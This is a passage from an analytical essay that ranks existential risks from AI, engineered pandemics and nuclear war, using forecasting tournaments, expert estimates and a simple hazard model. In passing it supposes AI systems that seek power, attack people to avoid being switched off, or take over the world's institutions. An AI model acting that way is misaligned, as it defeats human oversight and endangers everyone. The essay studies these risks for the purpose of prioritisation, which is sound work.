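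He was also unsure about AI. The game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote the book had no information about human values and were built to defeat an opponent. Language models are trained on a vast amount of writing about human values and don't have to act as independent agents. But some of the world's largest companies had begun to race one another, although governments had also started to take the danger seriously.

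The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, which introduces a later interview, still gives Ord's estimate of total existential risk as roughly one in six. In July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, meaning systems that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science. He considered an intelligence explosion unlikely but credible. In 2020 he had put the chance of AI more intelligent than humanity arriving within a century at only 50%. If he still thinks such AI would carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, his estimate of the risk from AI should now be above 1 in 10.

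### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's table contains one person's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to collect many people's. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, forecast a range of disasters. Over four stages, they discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them. They also wrote out their reasons, and the institute awarded prizes for good ones.

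Forecasts for 2030 can be checked against events, but the institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners. For the later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer those predictions were. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at this also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the method identifies good forecasts for the end of the century.

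The tournament defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The table shows median answers, which come from superforecasters in every row except the last.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.074% |
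| AI | 0.01% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | no figure | 1% | no figure | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | no figure | 0.8% | no figure | 0.01% |
| Other natural disasters | 0.0026% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 0.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI, according to AI experts | 0.35% | 12% | 0.02% | 3% |

Superforecasters considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their median estimate for extinction from AI was 18% of their median for an AI catastrophe, while the equivalent ratio for nuclear war was less than 2%. These ratios are rough, but they suggest that superforecasters thought a nuclear war would almost always leave survivors, while an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity might well be able to kill the rest.

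The ranking also depends on the date. The forecasters considered nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but for extinction by 2050 they gave AI 0.03% and nuclear war 0.01%. Nuclear weapons exist now, whereas people still had to build an AI capable of causing extinction. Anyone claiming that AI is or isn't the greatest risk therefore needs to specify a time period and a threshold of harm.

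The median for nuclear war, 0.074%, is close to Ord's 0.1%. Ord's figure is 26 times the median for AI and more than 300 times the median for engineered pandemics. Some of the difference arises because Ord also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and because his period runs twenty years longer. But the broader definition can hardly explain the gap for pandemics, because a disease is much more likely to end humanity's prospects by killing people than by causing survivors to lose control permanently.

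The figures for pathogens also come from a weaker procedure. The institute's funders worried that public discussion could give people dangerous ideas, so the institute asked about pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, without team discussion. The superforecasters' medians for individual causes of extinction add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes. They may have left room for unknown dangers, or the gap may exist only because medians for separate questions don't have to add up.

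### Why superforecasters and AI experts disagree

After months of discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters'. This may be because the experts expected advanced AI sooner. The survey after the tournament can test this explanation, because it asked people to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. If the groups disagreed only about when AGI would arrive, the gap should vanish under this assumption.

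The gap between superforecasters and AI experts narrowed somewhat when they assumed AGI by 2070. Among those who answered the survey, the median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts, so the difference fell from ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what AGI would do after it arrives.

The survey also asked about extinction by 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070. Superforecasters gave 3% and AI experts 7%. The gap is only a little more than twofold here because the superforecasters' estimate triples over the longer period, while the experts' barely changes. Part of the disagreement in the tournament may have been about how long a catastrophe would take, which matters less for a two-century question. However, only 23 experts answered, and the survey asked about human extinction from any cause, not just AI.

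In the teams' written reasons, sceptics emphasised how hard it would be to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little to gain from hunting them down, and people would fight back. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and that it would need to succeed only once. It might attack people to stop them from switching it off, or use up resources they need to live. Some participants expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because of the danger, while others expected them to hand over control because AI would run those systems more efficiently.

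The argument about remote populations is good evidence against extinction but much weaker evidence against an existential catastrophe. A machine that controlled the world's governments, factories and armies could leave villages in the Amazon alone and still permanently deprive humanity of its future. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction can therefore give a considerably higher probability to an existential catastrophe.

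Reciprocal scoring gives the sceptics uncertain support, because the scores may reflect familiarity with a small community as much as good judgement. People with higher scores tended to give lower risks, and the five highest-scoring AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. But superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had talked to for years. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

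The forecasts are also old, since the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a later comparison, Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. This weakens the overall figures more than the conditional ones, because a forecaster who misjudges when AGI will arrive can still be right about its dangers.

Despite their disagreement, both groups favoured AI when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. But superforecasters in the final survey put nuclear war first and AI second when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar suggests that they saw work on AI as underfunded, even though they didn't think it should receive the most money overall.

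### Estimates of the danger once AI exists

Estimates that assume advanced AI has arrived say more about *c* than overall probabilities do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith produced one as part of a chain of premises about the period up to 2070. It concerns what he calls APS systems, meaning highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation. As Hadshar reports them, the first four premises are:

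1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion (65%).

The product of these conditional probabilities is

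0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135.

Carlsmith put the final probability of an existential catastrophe at 5%, which implies that about 37% of these damaging outcomes would become one. Dividing that 5% by the 65% he gave the first premise, that APS systems are feasible, yields a risk of about 8% if they are.

Readers can use a chain like this to find exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can lower the 40% and keep everything else. However, nobody can measure any of the four probabilities to within ten percentage points, and small errors in the same direction compound. If all four were ten points higher, their product would be 25%, and if all were ten points lower, it would be 6%.

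In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to replace such judgements with base rates. He looked for events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI and asked how often they led to extinction, or what share of resources the newcomer took over. One such rate is the share of species that died out after a more intelligent species appeared. His figures range from zero to 67%, with the highest based on cases such as the disappearance of large animals after people arrived. Base rates from known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism, were at most 0.056%.

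Past inventions supplied another comparison. Freitas-Groff counted technologies that might have seemed capable of ending humanity and applied a version of Laplace's rule that starts with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

The chance is 6% if we count seven such inventions and 0.6% if we count 81. His own results cover almost the same range. They depend heavily on which inventions count as threatening and on the half success assumed at the start, because the record contains no extinctions.

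Freitas-Groff combined his comparisons in different ways and estimated the probability of human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 at anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. His estimates of the share of today's human resources that AGI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. One of the comparisons behind the higher figures is with governments and companies, which are in some sense more intelligent than any individual. Control by AGI isn't necessarily a catastrophe, since people could benefit from it, so Freitas-Groff places the existential risk somewhere between the two sets of figures.

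He called the exercise rough, and its results are very sensitive to technical choices. For the share of resources that a more intelligent species takes over, the ordinary weighted average of his figures is 6%, but the geometric mean, which gives more influence to very small values, is 0.014%, more than 400 times smaller. His work is moderate evidence that an AI takeover isn't too strange to deserve a probability of a few per cent, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 2% and 20%.

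People who work on these risks give higher figures. Before a February 2026 meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with the middle half of their answers between 14% and 50%. Respondents were not asked to assume AGI or to consider only AI as a cause. But their median date for AGI was 2033, so few of them can have given a low figure because they doubted it would arrive. The sample is strongly self-selected, because people who consider the danger small rarely work on preventing it. Some respondents pointed out that disempowerment need not be a disaster if human values continue to shape the future.

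The table gives the estimates that are conditional on the arrival of advanced AI, plus one more from Aird's database. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, gave his figures in a 2014 interview and said they fluctuated a lot.

| Source | Assumption | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | AI more intelligent than humanity within a century | Humanity permanently loses control of its future | 20% |
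| Carlsmith | APS systems are feasible by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | about 8% |
| Tournament superforecasters | AGI by 2070 | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters | AGI by 2070 | Human extinction by 2200 | 3% |
| Tournament AI experts | AGI by 2070 | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament AI experts | AGI by 2070 | Human extinction by 2200 | 7% |
| Armstrong, 2014 | "Actually superintelligent" AI | Humanity does not survive | 50% |

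None of these figures is exactly *c*, because none assumes an intelligence explosion. Armstrong's assumption comes closest, and he put the risk from AI in general lower, at 40%. This is consistent with *c* being higher than the risk from AGI alone, but one person's spoken guess is very little evidence.

### Frequencies, models and guesses

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. They judged the methods behind them by how well each uses the available evidence, how it treats uncertainty, whether a small research group can apply it and whether the results are useful for policy. They found that no method was best for every purpose and that researchers often cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

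The most reliable method is to count past events. If asteroids of a certain size have hit the Earth at a fairly regular rate, researchers can convert that rate into an annual probability. Beard and colleagues list asteroids, supervolcanoes and space weather among the hazards that researchers have assessed this way. Experts still disagree about how to interpret the record, and many volcanologists consider one widely cited supervolcano estimate too pessimistic. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because if a disaster had wiped out our ancestors, we would not be here to study it.

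Researchers can estimate how often a disaster that has never happened might occur by extrapolating from smaller ones. They often assume a power law, in which the frequency of events with at least *x* deaths is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. Suppose an attack that kills at least 1,000 people happens once a decade. An attack that kills eight billion, eight million times as many, should then happen about every 28,000 years if α is 0.5, but every 80 million years if α is 1. The small attacks in the record may fit both values reasonably well, and they don't show whether the same law holds for an attack that kills everyone.

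The choice of method can change a hazard's rank. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie modeled deaths from biological warfare and terrorism with a power law. Aird's database gives their result as a 0.00019% annual chance of existential catastrophe, or about 0.019% over a century. Ord gave 3.3% for engineered pandemics, partly because he expected biotechnology to become more dangerous. If his table used the lower number, engineered pandemics would drop from second place to below nuclear war and climate change.

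Estimates can also differ widely when researchers use the same method. Two groups estimated the danger of a pandemic from experiments that make influenza more transmissible. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

Researchers can't yet estimate AI risk by counting past catastrophes or extrapolating convincingly from smaller ones. Beard and colleagues mention Yampolskiy's attempt to learn from past AI failures, but it produced no probability. The published figures depend mainly on judgement, and the people who give them often admit this. In 2019 Christiano estimated that failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%. He added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number," and said he would give different numbers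 if asked again. Aird warns that such estimates also aren't independent, because many of the people who make them know one another and have seen each other's figures.

Estimates also reflect the concerns of their time. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, participants' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for engineered pandemics, and 1% for nuclear war. Priorities based on these figures would have given nanotechnology as much attention as AI. Twelve years later, Ord included nanotechnology among "other" human-made risks.

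Beard and colleagues recommend more structured ways of asking experts, such as the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. The persuasion tournament did much of this and made its participants explain themselves. AI experts and superforecasters still did not come close to agreement, but the tournament showed that they disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about the timing of its development. A ranking that combines a count of asteroids with a guess about AI can still be useful if readers allow for a far larger error in the AI figure. If Ord's figure for AI were 100 times too high, the corrected risk would equal his figure for nuclear war and still be 1,000 times his figure for asteroids.

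Analysts can also compare hazards without assigning probabilities. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the US government. A chart from it, reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), shows threats as ovals whose size and position indicate only qualitatively how the threats relate to one another. The chart gives no probabilities, which avoids false precision, but a reader who becomes more confident that a singularity is coming can't use it to work out how far AI should move.

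## How the probability of a singularity changes the order of the risks

A simple model, which is an illustration and not from a published study, shows how a forecast of the singularity moves AI up or down a list of dangers. Each year, until one of the two events happens, a singularity arrives with probability λ, and another danger, such as an engineered pandemic, causes an existential catastrophe with probability *h*. If a singularity arrives, it is an existential catastrophe with probability *c*. A catastrophe from the other danger rules out a singularity. For now, the model also assumes that a singularity ends the other danger, either because humanity has already lost its future or because superintelligent machines can prevent such disasters.

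### The break-even value of *c*

In each year that begins with the race still open, AI adds λ*c* to the total risk and the other danger adds *h*. Let *S* be the sum, over 200 years, of the chances that the race is still open when each year begins. The totals are then

AI risk = λ*c* × *S*, other risk = *h* × *S*.

Both contain the same *S*, so their ratio is λ*c*/*h*, and AI is the larger risk exactly when

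*c* > *h*/λ.

The length of the period changes *S* but, as long as the hazards are constant, not the order.

Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 a century, gives an *h* of about 0.00034 a year. An even chance of a singularity over two centuries gives a λ of about 0.00346. Dividing *h* by λ gives a break-even *c* of about 10%. The table repeats the calculation for other arrival probabilities and for Ord's figures on nuclear war (1 in 1,000 a century) and all natural risks together (1 in 10,000). In the table, *p* is the chance of a singularity within 200 years if no other disaster prevents it.

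| Arrival of a singularity | Break-even *c*: engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Natural risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 10% | 64% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| *p* = 50% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| *p* = 90% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| Median ten years away | 0.5% | 0.015% | 0.0015% |

Someone who puts the probability of a singularity, *p*, at only 10% still has to rank AI above nuclear war if *c* is more than 2%. For natural risks, the threshold for *c* is so low that almost anyone who takes the danger from AI seriously has to rank AI higher. The ranking is close only between AI and engineered pandemics.

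These thresholds are for existential catastrophes, not for global catastrophes, which kill a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.05% a year. If the chance of a singularity within two centuries is 50%, AI would need a 15% chance of causing a global catastrophe to rank above nuclear war, compared with a 0.3% chance for an existential catastrophe.

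### A higher probability and an earlier date

Raising λ makes a singularity more likely within the period, which raises the risk from AI directly. It also makes the expected date earlier, which leaves less time for another catastrophe to happen first. The next table shows both effects over 200 years for a *c* of 10%.

| Arrival of a singularity | Risk from AI | Risk from engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
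| Never | 0 | 6.6% |
| *p* = 10% | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| *p* = 50% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| *p* = 90% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| Median ten years away | 10% | 0.5% |

As the probability of a singularity rises from 10% to 50%, most of the change is in the AI column. Above 50%, the AI risk can at most double, because the probability of a singularity can't exceed 100%, while the pandemic risk can still fall to about a ninth of its value at 50%. Most of AI's further rise in the ranking therefore comes from the shorter exposure to pandemics.

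Two people with the same *p* can have different break-even values for this reason. The person described earlier, who gives 50% to the view that an explosion is impossible and otherwise gives it a 5% chance each year, has a break-even *c* of about 7%, compared with 10% for somebody who assumes a constant hazard with the same *p*. If an explosion is possible, this person expects it usually to come within a few decades, leaving little time for a pandemic. But however soon it comes in those cases, the break-even *c* can't fall below 6.6%, because the cases where an explosion is impossible still carry the full two centuries of pandemic risk.

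A constant *h* is also doubtful for engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as asteroids, build up for as long as people stay in a vulnerable condition, while step risks come all at once with a dangerous transition, such as the invention of a new technology. McAleese counts both synthetic biology and AI as step risks. How much a singularity reduces another step risk depends on which technology arrives first. Suppose the whole 6.6% pandemic risk arrived in a single year, fifty years from now. An even chance of a singularity over two centuries would reduce it only to 5.5%, because the singularity would probably come too late to help. A median arrival time of ten years would reduce it to 0.2%.

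### Why *c* usually decides the order

Moving from an even chance over two centuries to a median of ten years lowers the break-even value for pandemics about nineteenfold. The higher probability accounts for a factor of two, and the shorter exposure accounts for the rest. The published figures closest to *c* span a factor of fifty, from the superforecasters' 1% for extinction by 2100 to Armstrong's 50%.

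When *p* is 50% and the threshold is 10%, these estimates fall on both sides of it. Ord's 20% and Armstrong's 50% put AI above engineered pandemics, while Carlsmith's 8%, the tournament experts' 6% to 7% and the superforecasters' 1% to 3% put it below. When *p* is 90%, only the superforecasters' figures leave pandemics first or tied with AI. With a median date ten years away, every estimate puts AI first. So once *p* exceeds 50%, an argument about *c* is usually more useful than another argument about dates for judging whether AI outranks pandemics.

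The comparison uses Ord's pandemic figure throughout, which makes AI less likely to rank first. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100. With that hazard, the break-even *c* at even odds falls to about 0.04%, far below their own 1%. At even odds, AI therefore ranks first whether both figures come from Ord or both come from the superforecasters. Pandemics rank first only when Ord's figure for them is paired with someone else's lower figure for AI. Such a pairing may still be right, but estimates of *h* for pandemics are at least as uncertain as estimates of *c*, and a ranking that mixes sources should be labeled as such.

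The date may also change *c*. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. That would put the risk at 46% in 2026 and zero in 2072. If the median arrival is ten years away, the average *c* is about 32%, and AI is by far the largest risk. If a singularity has a 50% chance of arriving within two centuries, the average is about 7%, and the risk from AI is 3.5%, which is less than the 4.8% for engineered pandemics. McAleese calls his numbers very uncertain, and a steady fall to zero is probably too optimistic. But if researchers make any progress at all, early arrival gives them less time, which is a third way it raises AI's rank.

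### If other dangers outlast the singularity

Under the model so far, a singularity ends every other danger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue against this "all or nothing" picture, in which people either fail to align AI and lose everything or succeed and let it solve their remaining problems. They expect an intelligence explosion to compress decades of research into years or months, and to bring new bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has thought of yet. Some of these problems may arrive before a superintelligence exists to help with them, and people may have to make irreversible decisions before they know whether to trust its advice.

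Suppose, then, that pandemic risk continues after a singularity exactly as before. Over 200 years it is 6.6%, whatever happens with AI. The risk from AI is *p* × *c*, so AI is larger when *c* exceeds 6.6% divided by *p*. (This ignores the small overlap in which one catastrophe would have pre-empted the other.)

| Arrival of a singularity | Break-even *c* if pandemic risk ends | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
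| *p* = 10% | 64% | 66% |
| *p* = 50% | 10% | 13% |
| *p* = 90% | 3% | 7% |
| Median ten years away | 0.5% | 6.6% |

The assumption makes little difference to someone who doubts that a singularity will come, but a large one to someone who expects it soon. If the median date for a singularity is ten years away, the threshold rises thirteenfold. A forecaster who puts *c* at 3% and expects a singularity in the 2030s has to decide whether it would make the world safe from pandemics before saying which danger is larger.

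In this version, the ranking also depends on the length of the period. Over a thousand years at Ord's rate, the risk from engineered pandemics would reach 29%, so even a certain singularity would be the greater danger only if *c* were above 29%.

New weapons could also make the later hazard higher than today's. The break-even value at even odds would rise from 13% to about 17% if *h* doubled after a singularity, and to about 39% if *h* increased tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is a good reason to doubt that a singularity would remove other risks automatically, but it doesn't include an estimate of the later hazard. Aligned superintelligence could also help defenders as well as attackers.

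### AI as a multiplier of biological risk

AI can also raise *h* before any singularity by helping people make pathogens they could not otherwise make. If it multiplies *h* by *m*, the break-even value becomes *mh*/λ. Researchers study *m* indirectly by measuring "uplift", which is how much better a person does with AI than with the internet alone.

The uplift on written tests is large. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen virologists averaged 22% on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, while the latest AI models scored 55% to 61% unaided. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who used AI scored 28%, which was higher than the experts' score but about half the models' own. The study also found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. Ten people with no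 scientific background did the study's written and multiple-choice tasks, so it shows more about the models' knowledge than about how people in general would fare with them.

Answering written questions well also doesn't show that someone can produce a virus, so the non-profit Active Site ran a trial in a working laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the results of this trial, the first of its kind to be randomised. The 153 novices had eight weeks for tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group that had only the internet. Across all the tasks pooled, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a fivefold uplift in typical laboratory work with mid-2025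 models, but it can't exclude a doubling.

Newer models may do better. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, a problem that better models can fix. They also found the advice of 2026 models more accurate. Many people had attributed the result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can learn from text, and better models would help little if that were the whole explanation. The analysis weakens the trial as evidence about current systems, although inexperienced people still have to carry out the advice.

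Researchers have used forecasts to estimate *m* from laboratory skills. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI acquired several capabilities. One of those capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which the latest models do, according to the Hindustan Times.

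A later survey gave a smaller multiplier. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the result of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure, and the virologists were furthest off. After the forecasters saw the result, their median estimated probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They didn't expect that, since their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. But they had just overestimated AI and may have corrected too far.

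| Multiplier *m* | Basis | Break-even *c* at *p* = 50% | At *p* = 90% | Median ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect of AI | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 2.3 | 0.3% to 0.7%, given a fivefold uplift in the laboratory | 23% | 7% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.3% to 1.5%, given several AI capabilities | 49% | 15% | 2.5% |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too high for an existential risk. The forecasts concern outbreaks that kill 100,000 people, and a novice who can copy a known virus is far from able to end civilisation. Ord already expected biotechnology to become more dangerous when he chose 1 in 30, so multiplying his figure by the effect of AI may count some of that danger twice.

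AI help for experts may matter more for the worst pandemics. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had AI models propose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, objects that the viruses weren't really new, because the team had given the model extra training on close relatives of the virus it was then asked to write. Eukaryote compares this to training a model on one famous poem and then admiring its paraphrase. If so, the experiment is weak evidence that AI can design something unlike anything in nature.

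AI might raise the hazard even if no model ever helped an attacker. The essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, and that people will probably learn how within a hundred years. If AI brings a century of progress in a decade, ordinary research would produce that knowledge by 2036. In the model, the yearly hazard *h* then rises in proportion to the pace of science, so a tenfold pace raises it tenfold. With a median arrival ten years away, the break-even *c* goes from 0.5% to 5%. An early singularity would no longer save people from most of the pandemic risk, because much of that risk would also come earlier.

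Commenters on the essay replied that it assumes AI will speed up the attackers' science but not the defenders'. AI could also watch for new outbreaks or help develop vaccines, and developers could deliberately direct it to such uses. Some are already trying to do this. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up the development of medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. If defence gains more than attack, *m* is below 1 and AI needs a smaller *c* to rank first. The current evidence doesn't settle whether *m* is above or below 1 for existential risks, but a value between 1 and 2 seems easier to defend than 5.

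For nuclear war, the multiplier would have to be enormous to change much. Even if AI made an existential nuclear war ten times as likely, the break-even *c* at even odds would be only 2.9%.

### Aligned AI as protection

A singularity that goes well might prevent a pandemic, so AI can appear on a list of dangers and still make the world safer overall. Its rank on the list doesn't show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

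In the first model, a singularity ends pandemic risk. The pandemic risk over two centuries is 6.6% without a singularity and 4.8% with an even chance of one, a reduction of 1.8 percentage points. AI's own risk is about 0.49 × *c*, which is less than that reduction only if *c* is below 3.7%. If *c* is 2%, the prospect of a singularity lowers the total risk. If *c* is 6%, it raises the total, but AI still ranks below pandemics. If *c* is above 10%, it raises the total and AI ranks first.

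The essay on biological extinction risks questions whether this kind of protection would be good. It argues that to stop everyone on Earth from misusing advanced biology, an AI or a government equipped with AI would need almost complete control over science and perhaps over people. If that control were permanent and bad, it would itself be an existential catastrophe, and the pandemic risk would have moved into *c* instead of disappearing. The essay also expects biological risk to be lowest if AI goes very quickly from accelerating research to controlling the world, but this would leave people the least time to make AI safe. So *c* and the pandemic risk may move in opposite directions, and anyone who lowers both by assuming a fast and safe singularity would need to explain why speed wouldn't make it more dangerous.

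### Disasters that delay AI

A war or pandemic that falls short of an existential catastrophe could still stop AI research for a long time. If a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity has a probability of about 0.05% a year, as superforecasters estimate, and any such war rules out a singularity for the rest of the two centuries, then a 50% chance of a singularity falls to about 48%. Engineered pandemics remain possible after the war, so their risk rises slightly, but the break-even *c* only rises from 9.8% to 10.4%.

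Disasters that delay the singularity would have to be about ten times as frequent, at 0.5% a year, to raise the figure to 16%. Like any defeater, they have less effect if the singularity comes early.

A war might change *c* more than *p*. McAleese expects that a breakdown in relations between great powers would make agreements on AI harder and push countries into a race, which would raise *c*. A long delay after the war could lower *c* again if researchers used the time well.

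### Counting an AI-assisted pandemic

If a terrorist group used a chatbot to make a virus that ended civilisation, the event could be classed under AI or under engineered pandemics. Grey and Segerie put AI-assisted bioweapons under misuse, one of their main categories of AI risk, and note that most risks have several causes. Ord's AI row is for unaligned AI. A chatbot that does what a terrorist asks isn't unaligned in his sense, so the event fits better in his row for engineered pandemics.

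Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, goes further and assigns the danger to the weapon, whoever or whatever uses it. An intelligence with no connection to the outside world can't hurt anyone, he argues, and the weapons that would let it do so already exist in human hands. A superintelligence therefore only adds one more actor to those who could end civilisation. If *N* people can each do so with probability *P* a year, the median survival time of civilisation is

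ln 0.5 / (*N* ln(1 − *P*)).

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a *P* of one in a million, this comes to 231 years. One more actor of the same kind shortens it by 28 days. Sotos also points out that if people already have a 99% chance of destroying civilisation within twenty years, AI can add at most one percentage point to that risk.

The ceiling has little effect unless the human risk is extremely high. Sotos's 3,000 biologists together have a 0.3% chance of ending civilisation each year, nearly nine times Ord's rate for engineered pandemics, though Sotos also counts collapses from which people might recover. He also considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which equals the risk from 50,000 biologists and is about seventeen times the risk from his original 3,000. He answers that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely, and would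 come sooner, than a superintelligence that wants to kill everyone. His conclusion depends on that forecast, since the formula alone would support the opposite conclusion.

The choice of category can reverse an order without any disagreement about the world. If the share of pandemic risk that AI adds goes under AI, AI's yearly contribution is λ*c* + (*m* − 1)*h* and the pandemics' is *h*. AI is then larger when

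*c* > (2 − *m*)*h*/λ.

If AI doubles the biological hazard and the added pandemics count as AI risk, the right-hand side is zero, and AI ranks first if a singularity carries any risk. If those pandemics count as biological risk instead, the doubling raises the break-even *c* from 10% to 20% at even odds of a singularity.

If the chance of a singularity is 50%, *c* is 5% and pandemic risk is doubled until the singularity comes, the total existential risk over two centuries is 11.6%. Pandemics account for 9.2% and AI for 2.4% if AI-assisted pandemics are classed as biological risks, but AI accounts for 7.0% and pandemics for 4.6% if they are classed as AI risks.

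A third way to rank the dangers, which avoids the choice, is to calculate how far the total risk would fall if each one did not exist, much as Ord did for war between great powers. The total would fall by 5.0 percentage points to 6.6% without AI, and by 9.1 points to 2.5% without engineered pandemics. Pandemics again rank first. The two falls add up to more than the total risk because removing either AI or engineered pathogens would prevent every pandemic that needs both.

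## From a ranking of risks to a ranking of priorities

However, a government or a charity can only pay for work that makes a danger somewhat smaller, and the largest danger may also be the hardest to reduce. To set priorities, we need to know how much an extra million dollars or an extra researcher would reduce each risk.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

One common method compares problems by three factors. Scale is the amount of harm at stake, which for an existential risk depends on its probability. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already gets. Tractability, or solvability, is how much progress more work would bring. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, defines it as the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. The three factors then combine into a rough formula:

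risk removed per extra dollar = risk × share removed by a doubling ÷ current spending.

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, which is close to Ord's figures. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| Danger | Risk | Share removed by a doubling | Current spending | Removed by an extra $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2% | $500 million | 0.2 percentage points |
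| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 20% | $500 million | 0.6 percentage points |

AI is the larger danger, but the money does three times as much good when spent on pandemics. If pandemic work already received $5 billion, an extra $500 million would remove only about 0.06 points of risk, and AI would again be the higher priority.

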